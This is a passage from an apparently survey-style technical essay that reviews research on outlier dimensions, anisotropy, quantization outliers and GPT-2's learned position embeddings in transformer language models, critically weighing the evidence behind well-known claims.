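| Same, 4 largest activations zeroed | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Same, 4 random activations zeroed | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| Same, 6 largest activations zeroed | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| Same, 6 random activations zeroed | 40.6% | 6.1% |

Accuracy also fell sharply, so the lost stability may partly reflect general damage to the model. The small GPT was damaged far more than the released GPT-2 was in Owen and colleagues' test, which is another sign that results from one model of this kind don't transfer even to a closely related one.

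Fahradyan and colleagues also report large activations in image networks without attention, including a ResNet (a convolutional network). These networks have no attention sinks, so if their large activations are the same phenomenon, sinks can't be the whole explanation. But the study tracks the few largest values in each network instead of applying the thresholds of 100 and 1,000 times the median, and some of its cases may be much milder than those in Llama 2. A more direct test of the proposed function would be to try to fool the 7B models that have sandwich normalization or gates. These models predict text as well as the baseline with far smaller activations, and they should be easier to fool if the proposal is right.

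## Two general claims built on outlier dimensions: anisotropy and emergence with scale

Two well-known claims about transformers rest on *outlier dimensions*, hidden-state coordinates that are large at many tokens instead of just a few. One is that a transformer's token vectors all point in similar directions, a property called *anisotropy*. The other is that outliers emerge abruptly when a model reaches about 6.7 billion parameters. Researchers drew both claims from a handful of released models, and neither holds in its well-known form.

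### Two coordinates that BERT depends on

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched for extreme values among the learned scales and offsets of the normalization at the end of each BERT layer. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its scale and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT base has two such coordinates out of 768, numbers 308 and 381.

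They then set the scale and offset of the outlier coordinates to zero in every layer. In BERT base, this changes 48 parameters out of 110 million. The table gives the loss for predicting masked words in Wikipedia text. RoBERTa is a version of BERT that Facebook retrained with a different procedure.

| Model | Unchanged | Outliers set to zero | As many random coordinates set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
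| BERT small | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT base | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT large | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa base | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

Zeroing the two coordinates in only the first layer or only the last did almost no damage. BERT can also learn to work without them. When Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned it on nine language tests and then zeroed the coordinates, scores fell by 9 to 44 points, but when they zeroed the coordinates before fine-tuning, scores fell by less than 3 points.

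XLNet, ELECTRA and BART, other transformers of the time, have similar coordinates. GPT-2 was harder to damage. Disabling one coordinate in a 770-million-parameter version raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300.

The outliers' positions are quirks of individual models. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that Google's and Hugging Face's copies of BERT base have outliers at different coordinates and with opposite signs. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) reports them at dimensions 218 and 674 in a BERT base trained from another seed. The number of outliers can also change, as the released BERT medium has two and the one Kovaleva and colleagues trained themselves has one.

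### Position vectors, token frequency or the optimizer

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, traced the outliers to the learned position vectors that BERT and RoBERTa add to each token. When they trained RoBERTa without position vectors, the outliers did not appear. But when Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed selected weights in BERT's input embeddings, including the position vectors, the large values in later layers remained. The two results are compatible if position vectors help to start an outlier during training and later layers can maintain it without them. Position vectors can't be necessary in general, though, because Llama 2 7B has none and still has ten outlier dimensions.

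Puccetti and colleagues proposed token frequency as a cause of outlier dimensions. In BERT base, the size of the values at coordinates 308 and 381 correlates with how often the token occurs in the training data, while random coordinates show almost no correlation. To test the proposal, they trained BERT medium three times from the same starting parameters on differently prepared text. They then measured accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

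| Training text | Accuracy | With the most damaging outlier removed |
|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, many common tokens replaced with rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Removing an outlier did little harm when token frequencies were flatter. That supports the frequency explanation, but the altered text was also partly nonsense, and the model was already worse before the removal. Two coordinates still met the size criterion, so flattening the frequencies reduced the model's dependence on outliers but did not prevent them. The second row fits the explanation less well, because the remaining outlier became more important even though separators were about ten times rarer in that text.

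Puccetti and colleagues also found damaging outliers in a vision transformer, where removing two coordinates cut accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5% to 84.9%. An image model has no vocabulary of common and rare words, so word frequency can't fully explain outliers. They found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, which they attribute to those models' tiny vocabularies.

Neither explanation accounts for why the large values line up with single coordinates. Transformer layers read from and write to the residual stream through learned matrices. Rotating every vector in the stream and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's computation almost unchanged, but it would spread a value concentrated on coordinate 308 over all 768 coordinates. The architecture therefore gives individual coordinates little special status.

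The usual optimizer does treat them separately. Adam keeps a running average mᵢ of each parameter's gradient and a running average vᵢ of its square, and changes the parameter by

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε)

Because Adam rescales each parameter separately, training takes a different path if the coordinates are rotated. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) inserted fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from and write to it. The model trained about as well as usual, and no coordinate of its residual stream stood out. They also tested and rejected layer normalization and limited numerical precision as causes of the outlier dimensions, which left Adam as the most likely cause.

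These explanations can all be partly right. Frequent tokens or position vectors may lead a model to store a large common signal, and Adam may concentrate that signal in one or two coordinates.

### One coordinate and an average cosine of 0.99

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) averaged it over random pairs of words in BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo. Unrelated words should score near 0, but the averages were high, and in GPT-2's last layer the vectors for almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction. Researchers usually took this to mean that a transformer's vectors occupy a narrow cone and leave most of the space unused.

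Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, checked where the similarity comes from. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

so each coordinate's share of the average can be computed separately. The most extreme case was XLNet. In its last layer, coordinate 667 has a mean of 180. The other 767 coordinates have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

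Suppose that coordinate 667 is exactly 180 at every token and that the others vary independently around their common mean. Two random tokens then have an expected dot product of

180² + 767 × 0.084² ≈ 32,400 + 5 = 32,405

and each vector has a squared length of about

180² + 767 × (0.77² + 0.084²) ≈ 32,400 + 460 = 32,860

The average cosine is 32,405 / 32,860, or about 0.99, so the vectors look almost identical. Removing coordinate 667, one of 768, lowers the average to 5 / 460, or about 0.01, which makes the same vectors look almost unrelated.

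The measured average cosine in that layer is 0.88, lower than in the example because the large coordinate varies between tokens. The average one layer earlier is 0.98. The remaining coordinates are also slightly less evenly spread than the example assumes. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five largest contributors from each layer, the average cosine stayed at or below 0.25 in all four transformers they tested.

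| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT base, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa base, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet base, layer 11 | 0.98 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Word2Vec (an older word-vector model) | 0.13 | 3% | 8% |

The outlier coordinates also vary, so they change the ranking of word pairs, whereas a constant coordinate would only add the same amount to every comparison. Removing one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT left cosines that explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. Some of the variation in these coordinates comes from the large values on first tokens and full stops discussed under massive activations.

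This distortion had led several studies to conclude that the last layers lose word meaning, because cosine similarity there no longer matched human judgments of word similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel gave all coordinates equal weight by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the last layers matched human judgments about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the variance of the large coordinates remained.

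They also found that zeroing these coordinates in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. Kovaleva and colleagues saw XLNet's loss rise from 5.2 to 8.4 when they disabled two coordinates, but they did so in every layer at once. When they disabled BERT's outliers in the last layer alone, it also did little harm. These results are compatible because a coordinate can strongly affect later layers while having almost no direct effect on the output.

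### "Inherent" and "not inherent"

Two papers from 2024 have titles that contradict each other. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) starts from the standard explanation of anisotropy, which attributes it to rare tokens. During training, softmax pushes the output vectors of rare tokens in a shared direction, as it does with glitch tokens, and this was thought to make the whole space lopsided. If so, models that read and write single characters or bytes should show little anisotropy, because they have hardly any rare tokens.

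Godey and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity at every layer of several character-based language models, and all had high values in at least one layer. Those that work purely with characters or bytes were, if anything, more anisotropic than those that predict words or word pieces. In the speech models, every layer averaged at least 0.2. Most image transformers were anisotropic too, but MiT was not, and ViT had low values throughout. Most convolutional image networks were close to isotropic, meaning that their vectors pointed in all directions about equally.

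This is good evidence that rare tokens are not the only cause, but weaker evidence about the shape of the whole space, because a real cone and one large coordinate can produce the same average cosine. Godey and colleagues may partly have shown that outlier dimensions are also common in speech and image models.

They base their claim that anisotropy is "inherent" on two further experiments. In the first, they passed random vectors through an untrained BERT block, and the output was slightly more anisotropic than the input. Adding a shared vector to all inputs also made the attention weights more concentrated. In the second, they tracked a BERT model during training and found that in most heads the average query q̄ and the average key k̄ came to point in the same or opposite directions. The product q̄ · k̄ therefore grew in magnitude, which they argue helps heads focus sharply on a few tokens.

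That last step is incomplete. Any score can be split into four parts:

qᵢ · kⱼ = q̄ · k̄ + (qᵢ − q̄) · k̄ + q̄ · (kⱼ − k̄) + (qᵢ − q̄) · (kⱼ − k̄)

The first two parts are the same for every token *j* that position *i* can attend to, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the growth of q̄ · k̄ can't sharpen attention by itself. The third part can sharpen attention if keys differ along the direction of the average query. GPT-2's query bias helps produce its attention sink in this way. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they report correlations and have not proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

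Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, offer the large Pythia models as a counterexample because their embedding spaces are isotropic. They attribute this to the final layer normalization, whose parameters training has adjusted toward isotropy. They also followed the models through training and found that anisotropy did not develop as earlier theories had predicted.

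A single normalization can have this effect because it scales each coordinate separately. In the XLNet example, multiplying only coordinate 667 by 0.01 would cut the average cosine from 0.99 to about 0.02. The next step could still use all the information in the other 767 coordinates.

The two papers measure slightly different things. Godey and colleagues looked at the hidden states after every layer and called a model anisotropic if some of its layers were. Machina and Mercer's explanation concerns the last step before the output. Both sets of results would be correct if a Pythia model had very similar vectors in its middle layers and well-spread vectors after the final normalization. The large Pythias refute the claim that every transformer has an anisotropic output space, but they would refute the broader claim only if their inner layers were also isotropic.

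Measured anisotropy can vary considerably by layer. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) reports that anisotropy is highest in the middle layers of decoders (models that, like GPT-2, read from left to right) and more even across the layers of encoders such as BERT. Timkey and van Schijndel's cosines for GPT-2 small show the opposite pattern for a decoder, falling from 0.63 after layer 1 to 0.46 after layer 8, then rising to 0.89 after layer 12. So even the pattern across layers in GPT-2 small doesn't generalize to decoders, at least when different studies measure it.

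### Anisotropy in the gradients

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (ICML 2026), Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues looked for the cause of anisotropy in the gradients. They assume that the vectors for related uses of language lie near a smooth curved surface of few dimensions. Near any point, such a surface almost matches the flat plane that touches it there. A vector that moves a small distance *t* along the surface leaves the plane by only about κt²/2, where κ is the curvature. With *t* = 0.1 and κ = 1, the vector moves about 0.1 along the plane and 0.005 away from it.

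The gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the error signal multiplied by the layer's input, so updates are larger in directions where the input varies more. Bernas and colleagues argue that training therefore keeps strengthening the few directions along the plane. The effect should be greatest for frequent tokens, which stay closest to their typical position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less between training snapshots, with a correlation of about −0.5. In the two EuroBERT models, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1.

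To test the theory, they took early snapshots of ten models and found the main directions in which the activations varied. They then compared the gradient along these directions with the gradient along the same number of other directions. Early in training, the main directions usually had at least ten times as much gradient energy per dimension. This ratio was usually smaller later in training. At the input to the last layer of EuroBERT 610M, it fell from 20.6 to 1.6, though at the output of the first layer it rose from 69 to 256.

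Part of this result follows from how the test works. The gradient matrix is a product that includes the activations, so directions with large activations tend to have large gradients whether or not the vectors lie on a curved surface. An outlier dimension with high variance would produce the same pattern. The experiment also measures the anisotropy of gradients, not of token vectors, and its largest Pythia has 1 billion parameters. The experiment doesn't explain why the large Pythias end up isotropic.

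Other recent comparisons suggest that the amount of anisotropy depends heavily on the model and its training. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the embedding spaces of six large current models and found gpt-oss-120b about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined effective rank, a related measure of how many directions a set of vectors really uses. Larger batches (more text per training step) consistently raised effective rank and lower weight decay reduced it, without consistent effects on performance. High average cosine is common in transformers, but in the models behind the original claim it came mostly from one to three coordinates.

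### A jump at 6.7 billion parameters

Outliers became an engineering problem when people tried to store large models as 8-bit integers. As with massive activations, one large value forces all the others onto a coarse scale. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) solved this by handling the few outlier coordinates in 16 bits and everything else in 8. The table gives perplexity for five models that Meta trained with its Fairseq software.

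| Parameters | Full precision | Plain 8-bit | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 25.83 |
| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.55 | 15.93 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 12.45 |

With plain 8-bit storage, the 13-billion-parameter model was worse than the model half its size. To find out why, Dettmers and colleagues counted outliers in ten models. They classed a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. They chose these limits so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier.

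As model size increased from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions with outliers rose from 35% to 75%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all on the same six coordinates. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero increased perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing seven random coordinates increased it by 0.1%. Dettmers and colleagues described the jump in outliers as a phase shift, and it became a standard example of an emergent property, one that is absent in small models and appears suddenly in large ones.

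But when Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same models by perplexity instead of size, the outliers spread smoothly as perplexity fell. The number of outlier coordinates also rose steadily as perplexity fell, but not as size increased. They concluded that the emergence was not necessarily sudden and that size was only one factor among several.

The jump is also between two different kinds of model. The ten models were four GPT-2 models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, the five Fairseq models in the table, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. The point at 6 billion must therefore be GPT-J, and the point at 6.7 billion must be a Fairseq model. These two differ in size by 12%, but also in training data, software and design, and any of these differences could have produced the jump.

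Outlier dimensions already appear in BERT small, which has well under 100 million parameters. The change at 6.7 billion parameters was in how many layers and tokens they affected, as measured with one particular threshold.

### The same architecture without the jump

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues at Cohere (2023) tested whether model size alone causes the performance loss from quantization. They repeatedly trained a GPT-style model with 6 billion parameters from scratch, changing the training settings but not the architecture. They then converted each version to 8 bits and measured its average performance loss on eight language tests.

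The conversion reduced performance by 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1 and by 1.36% with 0.001. This agrees with the 7B retraining experiments described earlier, where less weight decay produced larger massive activations. More dropout increased the performance loss, while gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, reduced it.

The number format used in training also affected how well models withstood conversion. Of the two common 16-bit formats, the older one, fp16, has 5 exponent bits and covers a limited range of magnitudes, while bf16 has 8 and covers a much wider range with less precision. Training in fp16 made models more fragile, and with a weight decay of 0.01, conversion reduced performance by 1.73%. In one layer that Ahmadian and colleagues examined closely, the rounding error was 6.9 times as large after fp16 training as after bf16 training. Before conversion,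 all versions performed about equally well, except at the highest dropout rate.

They then trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with the best settings (weight decay 0.1, no dropout, gradient clipping and bf16). For the 52-billion-parameter model, the paper reports an average loss from conversion of 0.24% in one place and 0.26% in another, and a gain of 0.08% elsewhere. All three changes are negligible. OPT-66B, the closest model in Meta's OPT family, lost about 42% on a similar set of tests.

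None of the 6-billion-parameter versions had outlier dimensions by Dettmers and colleagues' definition, because no coordinate met the threshold of 6. This was true even of the versions trained in fp16 or with little weight decay, which conversion damaged most. So the four settings affected how much damage conversion did, but they can't explain why these models lack outliers when others have them. The explanation must be something all of Cohere's versions shared, such as the data, the software or a detail of the design. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried several adjusted definitions and found no clear link between the number of outliers and the damage.

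Size looked like the cause because of results from OPT, one of the few open model families that ran from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Dettmers and colleagues used it for their best-known graph, in which OPT models keep their accuracy in plain 8-bit form until 6.7 billion parameters and then collapse towards random guessing. The models shared a similar training recipe, so size was the obvious difference between them. But the graph shows the effect of size only under that recipe, which included fp16 training. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters trained in bf16, loses much less accuracy than OPT-175B when converted to 8-bit form.

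Ahmadian and colleagues found that all the learned scales in the layer normalizations of their 6-billion-parameter OPT are exactly 1.0, as if someone had fixed them in the code. This may or may not matter here. Meta made both OPT and the Fairseq models, which supplied most of the outlier counts above GPT-2's size, so the two lines of evidence for the jump were less independent than they looked.

Larger models may still be more likely to develop outliers under a given training recipe, since the larger Fairseq models had more of them. But both the outliers and the failure of 8-bit quantization depend on the recipe, so 6.7 billion parameters is not a general threshold.

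### Training with a different optimizer

Cohere's experiments all used AdamW, a common variant of Adam, so they could not test Elhage and colleagues' explanation. Later studies did test it, and most of them measure outliers by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and much higher if a few values are extreme.

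*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) compares Adam, which rescales each parameter separately, with optimizers that rescale combinations of parameters. Those optimizers produced far smaller outliers without slowing training. The paper also introduces a transformer block without the usual normalization, which had a similar benefit, and tests its methods on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

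Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, kept Adam but rotated the gradients before each step, so that its separate rescaling of each parameter no longer lined up with the model's coordinates. Together with off-by-one softmax, this reduced the kurtosis of the hidden states from 1,657 to 3.1. The softmax change is unlikely to be enough by itself, since GPT-2 still had massive activations when Mingjie Sun and colleagues tried it.

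*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has the largest training run by number of tokens. Park, Lee and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens using Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole. They also gave each normalization a single scale for all coordinates and added a learned projection after the embeddings. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, compared with 1,819 in a standard model. In 4-bit form, the model averaged 35.7 on ten tests, while a model trained with Adam averaged 26.5.

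Park and colleagues changed three things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the optimizer. Kurtosis also rises with massive activations, so we can't tell from a lower value which kind of large value disappeared. But the rotation experiments, which change little except how Adam's steps line up with the coordinates, also support a role for the optimizer. Adam is probably a major reason why large values settle on single coordinates. Nearly all the standard models in this field were trained with Adam or a close variant, so finding outlier dimensions in one more of them provides little evidence about transformers trained in other ways.

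## GPT-2's positional embeddings

Learned position vectors are one suspected source of BERT's outlier dimensions. GPT-2 also has learned position vectors, which are known for forming a helix when plotted in three dimensions. Most current models have no position vectors that could form a helix, so it is not a general solution to representing order, although it looks like one.

### Learned vectors, fixed waves and rotations

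Attention scores compare the contents of tokens, so by themselves they can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Cirrincione (2026) proves in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* that a transformer without a position signal gives each token the same output whatever the order of the text. The proof leaves out the *causal mask*, the rule that stops a position in GPT-2 from attending to later ones. With a mask, order affects the output even without a position signal.

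GPT-2 represents position by adding a learned vector pᵢ to the token embedding at position *i*. The 1,024 vectors start out random, and nothing in the design makes the vector for position 500 resemble the one for 501, so any structure among them comes from training. GPT-2 can't process more than 1,024 tokens at once because it has no vectors for later positions.

The original transformer used fixed waves instead. In the version that *CAPE* (2021) gives, the vector for position *n* has the coordinates

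cos(ωₖn) and sin(ωₖn), with ωₖ = 10000^(−2k/d)

for k = 1, 2, … up to half the vector's length *d*. Each pair of coordinates acts like the hand of a clock, and the hands turn at different speeds. Since cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the dot product of two position vectors is

p(m) · p(n) = Σₖ cos(ωₖ(m − n))

which, as *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) points out, depends only on the distance between the positions. One fixed rotation of the hands also leads from any position to the one *m* places later. The designers of the original transformer tried learned vectors too and found that they performed about as well.

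Rotary embeddings move the clock hands into the attention heads, where they turn the queries and keys. For one pair of coordinates with frequency θ, the score between positions *i* and *j* is

R(iθ)q · R(jθ)k = q · R((j − i)θ)k

where R(α) is a rotation by the angle α. Only the distance j − i remains. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, name Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek among the models that use this scheme. BLOOM uses a simpler one called ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance.

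### The shape of the 1,024 vectors

In 2023 Adam Yedidia studied the position vectors GPT-2 had learned, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In GPT-2 small, three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance, and along them the vectors formed a helix that ran from the early positions to the late ones. An engineer might instead have used one coordinate as a counter, which would put all the vectors on a straight line.

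The first position was an outlier that Yedidia left out of the plots. Ran-Milo and colleagues' work on attention sinks suggests it was an outlier because GPT-2 uses that position's vector to build its sink. The last position was also an outlier, for unknown reasons.

Yedidia plotted the positional embeddings of nine models, four from OpenAI and five GPT-2 models that Stanford had trained on a public reconstruction of OpenAI's data. All had a clear helix except GPT-2 XL, whose curve was only loosely helical. The helix therefore recurs across training runs, though its details vary. Stanford's helices had more loops and were less regular. In OpenAI's models, the embeddings of the first 100 positions lay partly along other directions, and leaving out those positions made the helix cleaner. Leaving them out made little difference in Stanford's models.

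The position vectors also overlap little with the token embeddings. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports that the cosine between a position vector and a token embedding never exceeds 0.15, and that this maximum occurs at a glitch token. About 30 directions capture the position vectors well, and the token embeddings hardly use most of them. The strongest of these directions are concentrated on roughly 40 of the 768 coordinates. Adam rescales each parameter separately, which probably explains why outliers settle on single coordinates. It might also explain this concentration, but that is a guess.

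Gibson also found that after about the first 100 positions, the vectors' lengths vary only moderately in the small, medium and large models. This could be useful because layer normalization rescales the combined vector according to its length. If eₜ is a token's embedding, pᵢ is nearly at right angles to it, and all position vectors have about the same length C, then

‖eₜ + pᵢ‖ ≈ √(‖eₜ‖² + C²)

The right-hand side does not depend on *i*, so normalization scales a word by the same factor wherever it occurs. Gibson suggests this as a possible benefit but did not test whether it is the reason for the stable lengths.

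### Explanations for the helix

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) gives the most developed explanation of the helix, which it treats as a packing problem. It starts from the idea that a model should represent neighbouring values similarly and distant ones differently, without using many dimensions. A straight line does this badly because normalization reduces each vector to little more than a direction, and the directions along a line span at most 180 degrees. Spacing 1,024 positions evenly across that range would put neighbours less than 0.2 degrees apart. A curve that winds through several dimensions leaves more room between them.

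Winding also causes what Gurnee and colleagues call ringing, where the cosine similarity of two points falls below zero and then rises again as the distance between them grows. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing. Gurnee and colleagues cite GPT-2's position vectors as one of the earliest observations of this pattern. Their simulation shows that this attraction and repulsion are enough to produce the shape, but nobody has shown that GPT-2's training exerts such pressures. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so some other pressure, perhaps competition with the token embeddings, would have to confine the positions to a few of them.

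Another explanation is that a helix makes it easy for an attention head to look back a fixed number of tokens. The same rotation and shift along the axis take every point of a helix to the point *N* places earlier, so a head could use this operation anywhere in the text. The averaging experiment below is evidence against this explanation for the most obvious case, *N* = 1.

In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024) attribute the shape to smoothness across positions. They averaged the hidden states at each position over many texts, subtracted the overall average, and computed the cosines between the results. They prove that if these cosines change smoothly with position, a few low-frequency waves are enough to reproduce them, so the averages lie near a low-dimensional curve. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies accounted for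 over 99% of the pattern in the cosines.

This explanation has had the best test so far. Song and Zhong trained a small GPT on addition problems, where neighbouring characters can have quite different roles, and the share was around 50%, compared with 84% in another small GPT trained on Shakespeare. The two models also differed in size and context length, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it suggests that smoothness comes partly from the data. It is less clear why ordinary text would produce smoothness. Cirrincione proposes that position vectors reflect differences in which words tend to occur at each position, and tested this theory with BERT on film reviews. The theory seems a poor fit for GPT-2, because developers usually cut training text into chunks without regard to where documents begin, which makes the mix of words at position 500 almost the same as at position 700.

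*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives similar curves for words about times and places from how the words' co-occurrence depends on the distance between those times or places. No one has extended the derivation to GPT-2's positions.

PCA itself can also make a curve look more meaningful than it is. It turns a random walk in very many dimensions into cosine waves, and the *k*-th component holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components hold about 83%, so GPT-2's 90% in three dimensions is not remarkable in itself. But a random walk moves ever further from its start, and the cosine similarities between its points fall steadily with distance. GPT-2's vectors keep roughly the same length, and Luo and Love found that the cosine similarities between these vectors rise and fall repeatedly. They computed the similarities without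 PCA, so PCA did not create the oscillation.

### Heads that find the previous token

Many transformers have previous-token heads, which attend mostly to the token just before the current one. The clearest example in GPT-2 small is L4H11 (head 11 of layer 4, counting from zero), which gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. The obvious explanation is that such a head uses pᵢ to identify the current position, determines which vector belongs to position i − 1, and attends to the token with that vector.

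Yedidia tested this by averaging neighbouring position vectors in groups of 5, 10 or 20. With groups of 10, positions 31 to 40 all get the same vector, so a head that relied on these vectors couldn't distinguish position 38 from 39. But GPT-2's output hardly changed, and performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100. L4H11 and two other leading previous-token heads, L2H2 and L3H3, attended almost exactly as before. Plots of all 144 heads showed a clear effect in only two, both in the first layer.

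The precise order must have come from somewhere else, and the causal mask can supply it. If a head at position *i* attends evenly to every token the mask allows, the first token gets a weight of 1/i, so its contribution to the head's output shrinks as *i* grows. Later layers can use this contribution to infer position. To test the idea, Yedidia kept the position vectors intact and stopped every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11, although its own attention was not restricted.

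Yedidia then isolated the position information that early layers add by feeding GPT-2 one word repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average hidden state. The remainder at layer 2 was again a helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the original but following a different path. Unexpectedly, L2H2's scores on this second helix increase towards later positions, with a dip at the current one, instead of peaking at the previous token.

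With made-up numbers, suppose that at position 40 the score rises by 1 with each position and that the head subtracts 3 for the current token:

| Position | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 (current) | 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Masked |

The previous token receives the most attention, about 58% after softmax. The head produces the dip by attending less to tokens that resemble the current one, so it makes mistakes when the same token occurs twice in a row. L4H11 has a much sharper pattern because it combines the results of several such heads. When Yedidia averaged the layer's position information in groups of ten, this damaged L2H2 severely but L4H11 only slightly.

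These experiments cover one model and show attention patterns for only a few prompts. They don't show that GPT-2 ignores its position vectors. Because the helix is smooth, the average of ten neighbouring vectors is close to each of them and still gives the model an approximate position. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-2 learns a distance-related preference that combines a wave and a straight line, which is consistent with using the vectors for approximate position.

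Retraining gives stronger evidence that GPT-2 doesn't need its position vectors. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) trained GPT-2 small five times, multiplying the position vectors by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 before adding them to the token embeddings. All five models reached similar perplexity, including the one with no position vectors. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that in models without position vectors, nearby tokens have similar hidden states even before training.

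### Oscillations in other models with learned vectors

OPT, Galactica (Meta's science model) and CodeParrot (a GPT-2 design trained on Python code) also have learned position vectors. Luo and Love measured how the cosine similarity of these vectors changes with the distance between positions.

| Family | Training text | Clearly periodic | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Web pages | All sizes | None |
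| OPT | General text | 350M | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B lose the periodic structure |
| Galactica | Academic papers | 125M and 1.3B | 6.7B tends towards a simple decrease |
| CodeParrot | Python code | 110M, with a different pattern from GPT-2 small | 1.5B differs from both the smaller CodeParrot and GPT-2 XL |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | Neuroscience articles | None | Weak decrease over 450 tokens, a dip below zero, then a return to zero |

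The peaks and troughs do not line up between models, so Luo and Love doubt that they reflect the structure of text. They suggest that the exaggerated oscillations in GPT-2 and OPT 350M could be training artifacts or degenerate solutions, but also that periodicity might help a model tell distant positions apart. They did not test either idea. One could test whether the oscillations help by smoothing them out of GPT-2's vectors, while keeping the general decline, and checking whether the model's predictions get worse.

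The comparison doesn't separate the effects of data, size and training recipe. Size alone can't be the cause, because in OPT the pattern is absent at 125M, present at 350M and absent again at 1.3B. Unlike the rest of its family, the 350M model also normalizes after each block instead of before. Luo and Love infer from CodeParrot that training data shapes the pattern, but CodeParrot and GPT-2 came from different developers, so their training recipes may also differ. Stanford's GPT-2 models had more loops than OpenAI's despite similar data, which suggests that the recipe matters.

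The size of the random starting values is one unmeasured factor. *Learning interpretable positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization* (2024) reports that this size affects what learned position vectors represent.

Researchers trained the neuroscience models on the same articles in forward, backward and scrambled order, which is the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. All three models had the weak pattern in the table's last row, so word order made little difference. The rest of the comparison has one model per cell and no repeated seeds. Among models with learned vectors, the helix is best described as dependent on the training recipe. It is common in GPT-2 models, but neither the design nor training on English text guarantees it.

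### Position in models with rotary embeddings

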